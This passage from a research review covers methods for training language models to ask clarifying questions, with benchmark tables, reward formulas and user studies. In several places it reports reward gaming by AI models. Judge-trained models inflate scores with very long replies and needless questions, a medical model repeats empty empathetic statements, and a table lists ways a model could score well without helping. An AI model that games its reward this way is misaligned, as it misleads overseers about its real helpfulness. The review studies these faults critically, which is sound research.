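| | Answer F1 | F1 after a question | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
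|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.581 | – | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With the log-ratio | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With the bonus | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both (CIGAsk) | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, and the log-ratio makes the answers that follow a question more accurate. In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" that differed between 2018 and 2019. A prompted model requested more context, got no new information and gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

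Roughly 60% of CIGAsk's questions were still unnecessary, because it asked questions in response to 26% of clear requests and only about 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous. The same training worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, which asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

The comparison between versions is also uncertain because each result comes from a single training run. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered F1 to about 0.70, a larger drop than removing the log-ratio caused. The researchers chose 0.3 using the same data on which they report the main result, so that result may be somewhat better than it would be on new requests.

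The simulated user also has to give reliable responses. With the small Qwen2.5-3B playing the user, F1 fell to 0.677. This simulator's response matched the intended meaning in only one of eight audited cases. In another, the model correctly asked which expense the user meant, and the simulator named the wrong one. CIGAsk would score that good question as unhelpful or even harmful.

When Li and colleagues trained a separate version on ambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA, it gave exactly the right answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% after imitation alone. The version trained on financial tables asked for clarification on only 9.4% of questions in NQ Open, the source of AmbigQA. It probably missed many that needed clarification, since Min and colleagues found more than half of such questions ambiguous. Li and colleagues describe the low rate as suitably conservative.

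### When there is no single correct answer

A request to book a trip or fix a program has no short answer whose probability a model could calculate. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a written description of the user's goal instead. They reward a question if the exchange raises the probability the model gives that description, and they average over the description's length so that longer descriptions don't count more.

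A customer-service agent completed 15.4% of its tasks alone and 17.8% with the help of a small model trained to ask questions on its behalf. With a version of the model trained on an LLM judge's ratings of the questions instead, the agent completed 13.2%. The two versions did equally well on retail tasks, which were like those used for training, but the judge-trained version did much worse on airline tasks. This difference is uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks.

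Deng and colleagues calculated the reward with the model's current weights, not frozen ones as in CIGAsk, so freezing the weights may matter less in some settings. They also found that when the simulated customer revealed the whole goal in response to any question, the model could earn a high reward by asking a generic one. They therefore trained with a simulator that gave details only in response to specific, relevant questions.

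Another method, *CLAIM* (2026), needs neither a correct answer nor a written goal. It has several models answer a request, groups similar answers, and measures how varied they are. It credits a question when a simulated reply to it makes the answers more alike. But if every model answers "121" at first and "46" after the simulated reply "just gold", the models agree both times, so the question gets no credit. The method can therefore miss ambiguities that all the models overlook.

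*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a way to use information gain without making it the reward. The model receives each question's expected information gain before choosing, but learns whether the question was worth asking from its success at the task.

### Asking for details that a user can provide

In software engineering, testing every question by its effect on the finished program would take a lot of compute. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, therefore studied which missing details made a coding agent fail. Removing information from real bug reports lowered the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure were the details most strongly associated with success, though the ranking of details was uncertain.

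The researchers then trained an 8B model, CLARITI, with a reward that averages four scores. These measure whether the questions avoid asking for information already in the report, avoid being generic or repetitive, have answers in the original report, and concern the kinds of details that matter most. If a set of questions fails one check, it earns nothing for that check or the later ones. This makes it harder for the model to score well with a stock question such as "Which version are you using?"

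| | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full bug report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, and their success rates differed by only 1.2 points, or three of the 250 test tasks. CLARITI asked about errors in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5, which may explain why it needed fewer.

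Removing the answerability score cut CLARITI's success rate to 24.4%, and removing the relevance score cut it to 32.0%. It isn't clear why removing the answerability score mattered so much, since the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. The model trained only by imitation had a slightly higher share, 38%, but solved far fewer tasks. Answerability also depends on what the original report contains, and a real developer might know more or less than that.

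### Letting a judge grade the question

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal. An LLM judge reads the conversation and grades each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The reward also depends on whether the model marks its reasoning and question correctly. Neither part measures whether the task succeeds or what the user says next.

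Training Qwen2.5-7B on artificial conversations about restaurant bookings, hotels and travel raised its success rate from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened the average conversation from 8.1 to 5.8 turns. DPO training reached practically the same success rate, 45.7%, using pairs of one successful conversation with questions and one failed conversation without them. The judge's grades may therefore have added little to what the model could learn from which conversations succeeded or failed. The training and test conversations came from the same part of one dataset, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

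SpeakRL still judges each question in isolation, like the standard preference labels. It avoids the usual penalty for asking because the judge grades only the quality of the question, without comparing it to an immediate answer. The format reward can favour asking, since a reply without a question may get only partial credit. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not penalise unnecessary questions.

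Other projects have had similar problems. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained with a small LLM judge learned to raise their scores with very long replies and unnecessary clarifying questions. These tricks were less effective with a stronger judge. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a medical assistant whose developers read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day to catch such behaviour. Early in training, they found the model repeating empathetic statements that contained little information.

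### What each score requires

The methods differ in how much a developer must know about the request and in what can go wrong:

| Method | What it needs | How a model could score well without helping | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | A judge that can rate replies under guessed readings | Give long answers that cover many readings | Yes, if the judge is reliable |
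| Andukuri and colleagues | A gold reply written with knowledge of the asker | Ask generic questions, or keep asking | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | A correct answer and an ambiguity label | Ask questions that make the simulator reveal the answer | Tested only with short answers |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | The complete request and a ranking of useful details | Ask about details that look important to the judge | Yes, in fields where a developer can rank the details |
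| Acikgoz and colleagues | A judge of question quality | Ask well-worded but unnecessary questions | Yes |

Scores that need a correct answer are harder to inflate with good wording, but many requests have no correct answer. Using a gold reply makes it possible to score recipes and advice too, although this can favour the reply that GPT-4 happened to write. A judge can grade almost any question, but its grade may have little to do with whether the response helps.

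None of these methods adds human preference labels comparing replies, so they don't rely on a rater who assumes "all medals" and dislikes being asked. Scores such as the log-ratio also measure the size of an improvement, which a count of votes does not. Developers can calculate these scores for thousands of simulated conversations without waiting for people to rate them.

But the developer then has to supply information that people's choices might have revealed, such as how common each reading is. CIGAsk's ambiguity labels come from people, but they don't show whether an ambiguity is important enough to justify an interruption. Even if 95% of askers meant all medals, its bonus would favour asking as long as the dataset labelled the request ambiguous. REVOIR can account for the interruption explicitly, but it needs a realistic estimate of how much a question bothers the user.

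## Labels with the context or the rule written down

The rewards in the previous section replace the rater's preference with a calculation. A developer can also keep the rater and the single reply, but tell the rater in writing what the asker meant or when a clarifying question deserves credit.

### Telling the rater what the asker meant

Raters split over the medals question because they have to supply the reading themselves. Suppose 100 raters compare "121" with "46", and 60 of them assume that the asker wants all medals. A developer could show them the same pair with a note about the asker:

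| Note to the raters | Votes for "121" | Votes for "46" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| The asker wants all medals | 100 | 0 |
| The asker wants only gold | 0 | 100 |

The notes turn one divided pair into two clear ones. The notes also have to be part of the reward model's input. If the developer removed them and pooled the labels from the two clear pairs, the votes would be 100 to 100, and the reward model would learn that the answers are equally good.

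Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, want developers to name the context and then collect a preference for it. Distributional reward models, by contrast, predict how much raters will disagree but don't identify the cause. To build a dataset in which the preferred reply changes with the context, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write two good replies to each of about 11,000 prompts, along with two contexts that favour different replies. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A reply about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and a reply about sales is better for a student entering a business competition.

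The contexts come in two forms. A "criterion" names the feature that matters, such as the economic impact of the topping. A "scenario" describes the asker's situation and leaves the judge to work out what matters. The table shows how often each model picked the intended reply. Without a context, every model scored about 50%, by design.

| | With a criterion | With a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 75% |
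| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 93% | 81% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 87% | 75% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 99% | 96% |
| People, on 100 samples | 97% | 95% |

The trained model had an advantage here because its training examples came from the same process as the test. But it also improved from 68% to 79% on a set of context-dependent preferences that other researchers had made.

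Judges don't always use the context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to rate bad replies higher, so a judge that followed it should have disagreed with most of the original labels. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B Instruct still agreed with 87% of them. The Mistral model agreed with 51% before training on reversals and 29% after.

### The effect on agreement and rankings

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) represents context as follow-up questions with answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes". Language models wrote the questions and several possible answers to each, and the researchers sampled one consistent set of answers per request. They used 1,881 requests from popular benchmarks, with about nine question-answer pairs each. People who checked a sample judged 76% of the questions important and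 about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

Three people then compared each pair of replies. Without context, 66–71% of their votes matched the majority's choice. This rose to 71–75% when they saw the context, and to 74–76% when the models had also seen it before replying. Only one of these increases was statistically significant. Three people voting at random would score 75% if they chose between the two replies, or 63% if they could also choose a tie, so the agreement was weak even with context. LLM judges became more consistent, going from 64–73% to 75–81% when only the judges saw the context.

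Context also changed which model won. The table gives the win rates for GPT-4o against Gemini-1.5-Flash, with the remaining comparisons ending in ties.

| | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 40% to 49% | 39% to 53% |
| Only the raters see the context | 41% to 51% | 54% to 46% |
| The models and the raters see it | 53% to 33% | 68% to 32% |

The middle row is the best test of the labels because the replies stay the same. Adding context reversed the LLM judges' ranking in all three pairs of models tested, although one pair had been nearly tied, but it didn't reverse people's ranking in any of them. People's rankings changed only when the models wrote new replies using the context, which partly tests how well the models follow instructions. With only 100 requests per comparison, the study could have missed smaller changes in people's judgements.

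Malaviya and colleagues suggest that LLM judges check the context item by item, which magnifies small differences between replies. People rated more pairs of replies as ties when they saw the context. With the context, both people and LLM judges cited style, length and other surface features about 5–7 percentage points less often in their explanations.

Most of these requests were unlike the medals question. GPT-4o sorted an initial 3,580 benchmark requests and labelled 76% of them open-ended, 18% incomplete and fewer than 2% ambiguous. The last figure may be too low, because the definition emphasised words with several meanings, as in "What is a transformer?", and models often miss the kind of ambiguity that people found in more than half of the AmbigQA questions. Still, the experiment mainly shows what happens when raters learn about an asker's circumstances and tastes, and provides less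 evidence about competing readings of the words.

### When nobody knows the reading

Labels with notes about what the asker wants teach a model that "46" suits someone asking for gold medals and "121" suits someone asking for the total. Real users don't include such a note, and the labels don't teach the model how to respond without one.

Labels made with the context written down can make clarifying questions look worse. A rater who already knows that the asker wants gold medals doesn't need a reply that asks "All medals or just gold?" In the study by Malaviya and colleagues, each context is in effect a clarifying question that the asker has already answered. The human raters also had to check whether each reply met the requirements in the context before choosing the better one, and a reply that only asks a question meets few of them.

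A developer could combine the labels by averaging over the possible contexts. Pitis and colleagues show that the error in comparing two replies this way has two sources:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

Here Δ_z is the difference in value between the replies in context z, p(z) is the share of askers with that context, and Δ is the average difference over all askers. The hats mark the model's estimates. The first sum measures mistakes about which reply suits a known context, and the second measures mistakes about how common each context is.

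With the values used throughout for the medals question, "121" is worth 0.15 more than asking if the asker wants all medals and 0.85 less if they want only gold. With a 60/40 split, the average difference is −0.25, so the model should ask. If the model estimates the split as 90/10, it calculates an average of +0.05 and answers "121". Its values for both contexts are correct, so the whole error of 0.30 comes from using the wrong split in the average.

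Notes about the reading can't provide those shares. Context labels can correct the rater's reading, and averaging them avoids the error of counting votes. But the values in this calculation also include the answer that follows the question, which a rater who judges a single reply doesn't see.

Guessing the context is also harder than using it. Without context, the trained Mistral model agreed with 77% of human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. With a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and the replies, it agreed with 78%. When GPT-4 had also seen which reply the person chose, agreement rose to 91%. That last context may have given away the choice, but the small gain from the guess made without seeing it shows how little a prompt can reveal about the reasons for a preference.

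Earlier choices by the same person are more informative. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five invented users and choose between replies, both on the test set and on small samples of the training set. GPT-4 Turbo then inferred a profile of each user from the training choices alone. The trained model predicted the users' choices 53% of the time without a profile, 76% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80% with the original profile. A profile can record that someone likes short answers or works in finance. It is less useful for the medals question, because whether a person wants the total or only the golds may change from one day to the next.

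### Published rules about asking

If the intended reading of a request is unknown, a developer can tell raters how a good reply should handle the ambiguity. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT contractors such instructions, but only for requests that looked unclear or confusing, so they would have made little difference to the medals question.

More recent rules appear in documents about how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz lists a rule from the 2025 version to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions "when appropriate". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) also wanted assistants to consider which of their actions depend on assumptions about what the user intends. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

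OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document is now organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. The subsection's approach is close to that of Pitis and colleagues, except that the model has to find the context itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

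A published rule is weak evidence about the labels behind a model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is still exploring ways to train them on it. The older rule also seems to have had little effect on how models handle vague requests. GPT-5.4 came out after OpenAI published that rule, but it almost never asked about the unclear tasks in VagueBench. Perhaps the labels never rewarded asking, or raters and models took "when appropriate" to mean "rarely".

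Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. It covers the mainline, general-use models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A reader therefore can't assume that a principle in the constitution guided the training of every Claude model, let alone the choice between two particular replies.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), about a medical model, shows a clearer link between a rule and training. The developers instructed the models that wrote KMed's training replies to identify missing information that "could materially change the answer," ask focused questions when needed, and give useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible. They trained KMed on some of these replies and used others to write and check scoring criteria.

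All four models that wrote replies scored higher on a medical benchmark with the instruction than without it. Questions may explain only part of this gain, because the instruction also told the models to check requests for mistaken premises. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites a study in which prompts to ask clarifying questions made models perform worse. The KMed instruction is better in that it calls for questions only if the missing information matters. For the medals question, it would also allow the answer "121 in total, 46 of them gold".

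### Criteria written for each request

Under a general rule, raters still have to notice that a request is ambiguous. A developer can instead have an expert study each request and write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 physicians.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and that a reply's score is the points it earns divided by the highest possible total. One of the benchmark's seven themes, "context-seeking", covers cases where a model should notice that an important detail is missing and ask for it. Other criteria discourage questions. For example, when a user writes that a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is rapidly getting worse, a reply earns 5 points for being relevant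 and not seeking unnecessary context.

For the medals question, an expert could write a criterion that gives a response 5 points for asking which count the asker wants or for giving both. A rater who had thought only of total medals would still award the points. Raters would also give clarifying questions credit that they would otherwise withhold because they don't see the next turn. The credit is the same whoever applies the criterion, so a majority of raters with one reading can't outvote the others. But this works only if the expert noticed both readings.

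The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes context-seeking on HealthBench as unreliable even in the best models of the time. Scores on the benchmark have since bunched together so closely that *InclusionMed* (2026), which tested eight current models, left it out of its index. It used HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' requests. An LLM judge graded the replies, and the table shows the weighted share of criteria the replies met in two categories.

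| | Information gathering and clarification | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 67% |
| Median of the top ten models | 66% | 72% |

Information gathering and clarification had the lowest median score of the eight categories and was the weakest for seven of the ten models. The gap is modest, though, and some categories may have harder criteria than others. The scores measure only how well replies matched what physicians wanted to see. Nobody answers the models' questions, so the benchmark can't show whether the answers would have improved the advice.

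*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) has the person who prepares a case first divide the missing details into essential ones and merely useful ones. A model that misses an essential detail, or asks for it too late, can score at most 2 out of 5. A suitable question counts even if the patient can't answer it, and the rater records separately whether the information arrived. The scale still needs testing, but the same distinction would help with ordinary chat requests too.

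### Rubrics as training rewards

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, used rubrics to train a model to ask for missing details. They had a language model remove details from exam-style questions in medicine and mathematics and list what it had removed. In one example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain became a question about "a patient" with chest pain. The missing items were his age, medical history, the sudden onset of the pain and the details of his heart trace.

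At each turn before the last, a judge checks the model's message against the list:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers instead of asking | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing items | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1 |

The judge then plays the user and reveals only what the model asked for. On the last turn, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and another question loses 2. The reward for a question depends only on the list, not on the user's response, which the researchers simulate so that the conversation can continue.

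The table compares Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training with a much stronger model, on 400 incomplete questions.

| | Correct answers | Obtained every missing item before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 62% | 68% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 57% | 12% |

Training nearly doubled the small model's accuracy. Gemini answered 57% of the questions correctly even though it rarely got all the missing details, which suggests that many items on the lists weren't essential. Some of its answers may also have been good guesses.

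After learning to ask questions, the small model scored 94% on complete questions from MedQA, a medical exam, up from 65% and about the same as Gemini. This gain is surprisingly large. The same judge model set the training rewards and graded the test, so the small model may partly have learned to give answers that judge scores highly. Limited checks with other judges suggested that the verdicts on final answers were stable.

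*QUBRIC* (2026) instead starts by rewriting vague requests as narrower scenarios, because its developers found that they couldn't write precise criteria for open-ended ones. This makes the reward more reliable, but it also fills in the information that a model would otherwise have to ask about. Like a note about the asker's meaning, it teaches the model to answer a clear request well.

### Rewarding the form of a question

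A rule can favor asking over answering even when the question is useless. In the scheme by Zhao and colleagues, the model loses 0.8 points for a question that addresses nothing on the list and 2 points for answering immediately, even if the answer is correct. Penalizing immediate answers more makes sense only if every request lacks something important. After training, the model answered directly on 62.5% of clear tasks from another benchmark, down from 100%. The reported rates are all consistent with a sample of only eight clear tasks, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

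A test can have the same fault. Zhao and colleagues also gave models questions that contained a false claim, and Gemini answered 84% of them correctly. In a strict version of the test, models had to use their first turn only for clarification. Gemini answered immediately in 387 of 400 cases, and its score fell to 1%. Zhao and colleagues describe the strict version as a stress test rather than a model of normal conversation, but training on such a score would teach a model to delay correct answers.

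*Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, bases its reward partly on wording. A clarifying question earns credit if it follows patterns with words such as "what" or "which" and includes a keyword for the type of ambiguity, such as "country" or "city". "Which country is this?" could therefore earn that credit even if the country doesn't affect the answer. Similarly, a reward for questions containing "medals" and "gold" would give credit to "Do you like gold medals?"

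One advantage of rules is that people can read them. Anyone can compare −0.8 with −2 in the table above and see that the model will learn to avoid immediate answers. The counselling reward model that came to favour stacked questions had no written rule to inspect, so Baldo and colleagues needed another language model to work out what it was rewarding. A developer who finds a fault in a rule can also change it quickly, whereas changing raters' habits means collecting new labels.

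A readable rubric can still be unreliable, because a judge has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run with about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 and the replies became a third shorter, so longer replies don't explain the higher score. But the training score began to fall after the third pass through the data, and the researchers had used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model.

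Rules are also quick to write only if they are general. A rule such as "Ask if missing information could change the answer" leaves raters to recognise the missing information and decide whether it matters to enough askers to justify a question. An expert who knows the possible readings and roughly how common they are can settle both matters in a rubric for each request. Language models can write many such rubrics, but the lists in Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggest that these include many details that an answer doesn't need.

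## What a clarifying question costs the user

Whether the model should ask about the medals depends on the penalty for a question, which was 0.1 in the example. With no penalty, a model should ask whenever fewer than 95% of askers share the most common reading. With a penalty of 0.4, it should ask only if fewer than 55% do. Every training design sets such a penalty, even if its developers never chose one. Zhang, Knox and Choi set it close to zero by favoring the direct answer only when it ties with asking, and CollabLLM penalizes token use.

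### What the price stands for

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several AI agents. It counts four costs: the interruption when a question arrives, the time it takes to answer, the delay to the unfinished task, and the agent's own search for the missing information. In the paper's example, one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The same person has to answer both questions, so answering one delays the other.

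An agent with other work to do may do better to ask early, because the person can reply while it works. An agent that might find the answer in old records has a reason to look there first, but that reason weakens with each failed search. Suppose the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, the second has a 21% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 14% chance if both fail.

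In a chat about medals, the delay is a few seconds and the price is mostly effort and annoyance. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, estimate these by charging each question

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

where r is an LLM judge's rating of how easy the question is to read and answer, and v is its rating of how worthwhile the question is. A question gets a high v only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. If "All medals or just gold?" had an r of 18 and a v of 9, it would cost 1.2. "Is this for a quiz or an essay?" is just as easy to read, but with a v of 1 it would cost 2.0.

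Two annotators compared 60 pairs of customer-service conversations, where both conversations in a pair had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. The judge's rating of how worthwhile the questions were predicted their choices 74% of the time, and the number of words in the questions predicted them 57% of the time. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones, although these annotators only read the conversations and didn't have to answer the questions.

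A study in which people did answer questions shows why counting them isn't enough. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to recover details missing from image requests. In 456 rounds, 76 people tried to recreate a photograph by writing a prompt and answering as many questions as they liked, up to 15.

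| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The trained assistant's images came closer to the photographs. Using it took fewer questions and less time, but more words.

People's patience also depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) reports an online experiment with a product-search system in which users answered 11 to 21 questions on average. But 12–17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. If 15% of users gave the wrong reply to "All medals or just gold?", the success rate after a question could be no higher than 85%, and asking would be worth at most 0.75. Sometimes the user can't answer at all. *Asking What Matters* gives the example of a coding agent that asks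 about the internal state of a cache manager. The answer might be useful, but most users wouldn't know it.

### How the price changes the best reply

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the prices in the model's prompt. The model's reward is

accuracy − α · (number of questions) − β · (words in the final answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. A question is worth asking if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Adding a second reading to the answer is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than β times the extra words.

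The accuracy gained by asking a clarifying question varies widely. Making an untrained Gemma model ask before answering raised its accuracy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions by only 2 points, from 14.3 to 16.3, but on PACIFIC's financial questions by more than 10, from 52.3 to 62.7. If a question had to add more than 5 points to be worth asking, the average question would qualify on PACIFIC but not on AmbigQA.

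After training, Gemma asked clarifying questions less often as the penalty for asking rose. On AmbigQA, it asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the penalties but not trained on them, asked more often as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, going from 34% to 22%, but it listed several readings of the request in more than half of its answers even when the penalty for words was high.

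A developer can instead cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues tried this with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a cap, the models scored an average of 49.4 out of 100.

| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
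| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The points lost look small because the models earned much of their score without asking anything, so the last column is a better guide to what is lost under a cap. Questions beyond the third added 1.8 points per unit of attention, so a cap of three suits users who would give up about 2 points or more to avoid using one unit.

The best limit on the number of questions also depends on the model. On telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points by asking an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points by asking an average of 5.7. If each unit of the user's attention took 3 points off the score, the three most efficient models would do best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

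### Models that ask too much or too little

Ta and colleagues, whose reward for a conversation includes deductions for tokens and unhelpful behaviour, also measure how far a model falls short of a good strategy:

regret = reward of a reference planner − reward of the model

The planner chooses from the benchmark's own list of useful questions, so it is a strong but imperfect standard. Ta and colleagues divide the regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate answer, to account for some requests being harder than others. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, and 1 means it did no better than answering immediately.

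The token cost covers what the model writes, not the user's effort. The last column of the table therefore recalculates the value of each model's conversations by subtracting only the penalty from the medals example, 0.1 per question.

| | Questions per conversation | Identified the meaning | Normalised regret | Value at 0.1 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 | 84% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
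| GPT-4.1 | 1.2 | 79% | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 1.2 | 75% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1 | 80% | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| K2-Think V2 | 4.1 | 74% | 8.75 | 0.34 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the meaning as often as GPT-4.1, but it needed almost twice as many questions and did hardly better than an immediate guess. K2-Think V2's very large regret comes mainly from how much it wrote. It is still last at 0.1 per question, but by much less. By contrast, K2-V2 almost never asked a question, and it identified the meaning in only 39% of conversations.

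Prompting had little effect. Short guidance on when to ask and when to answer raised Qwen 3.5 Flash's reward from 0.57 to 0.59 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.56 to 0.58. When Qwen was shown one example conversation instead, it asked slightly less, and its success rate fell from 71% to 69%.

The user's behaviour mattered more. When the simulated user sometimes gave conflicting replies, Qwen asked 2.3 questions instead of 1.1, succeeded slightly less often, and its reward fell to 0.40. Such users have to answer more questions for about the same result, so a developer who uses a cooperative simulator to set the penalty for asking questions will set it too low.

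### A good question followed by a wrong answer

Answering a clarifying question takes the user time and effort, whether or not the next reply is right. Su and Healey fine-tuned two small models on PACIFIC and measured how often that reply was right. Before this training, both models almost always answered ambiguous questions directly.

| After fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
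| Asked when the question was ambiguous | 68% | 71% |
| Correct final answer after asking | 28% | 18% |
| Correct answer to a clear question | 38% | 36% |

Both models were weak at financial questions in general, so not all of the wrong answers came from mishandling the user's reply. The simulated user also replied "irrelevant" to any clarifying question that didn't match the expected one, so some wrong answers came from asking the wrong question. Still, both models did worse after asking for clarification than on questions that were clear from the start.

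At these rates, a model can do better by answering without asking. Suppose 60% of users intend the most common reading of a request, and the model answers that reading as accurately as it answers clear questions. Answering without asking is then worth 0.38 × 0.60 = 0.23 for Llama and 0.22 for Qwen. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, a clarifying question is worth only 0.18 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen. Qwen should answer without asking even if there is no penalty.

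Training the model only to choose between asking and answering would not address this problem. Su and Healey tried to fix it with more data, with modest results. One extra synthetic exchange per training conversation raised Llama's overall share of correct conversations from 34% to 38%, and further exchanges added little. Chen and colleagues' use of simulated continuations in training is more promising, since it improved answers given after a clarifying question by 7 points on the same benchmark.

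### People check less after answering questions

Users may not notice a wrong answer, and answering a clarifying question first may make them less likely to notice it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment. Each person completed three of six scenarios. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before each reply, and the other half got the reply immediately.

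Each scenario required three smaller decisions, each with a firm requirement and a free choice. For a smart lock, the requirement might be installation within a week, and the choice might be whether to install it oneself. The researchers assembled the replies from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Each person saw three replies, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The requirements stayed on the screen, so anyone could find the errors by checking the replies against them.

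| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt that it understood their needs (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted an erroneous reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All of these differences were statistically significant. People felt less need to double-check, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly, so they seem to have felt that this particular task needed less checking, not that the assistant was more reliable in general. Few found the questions an effort, so an estimate of the burden on users based on how much they mind answering would leave out the drawback that they feel less need to check.

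Participants who answered questions missed errors more often in the parts of the reply that a question had covered. They accepted 72% of the faulty paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about and pointed out the error in 23%. On other topics, they accepted 59% and pointed out the error in 37%. Someone who has just said they will install the lock themselves may see that the reply respects this and overlook the two-week delivery time.

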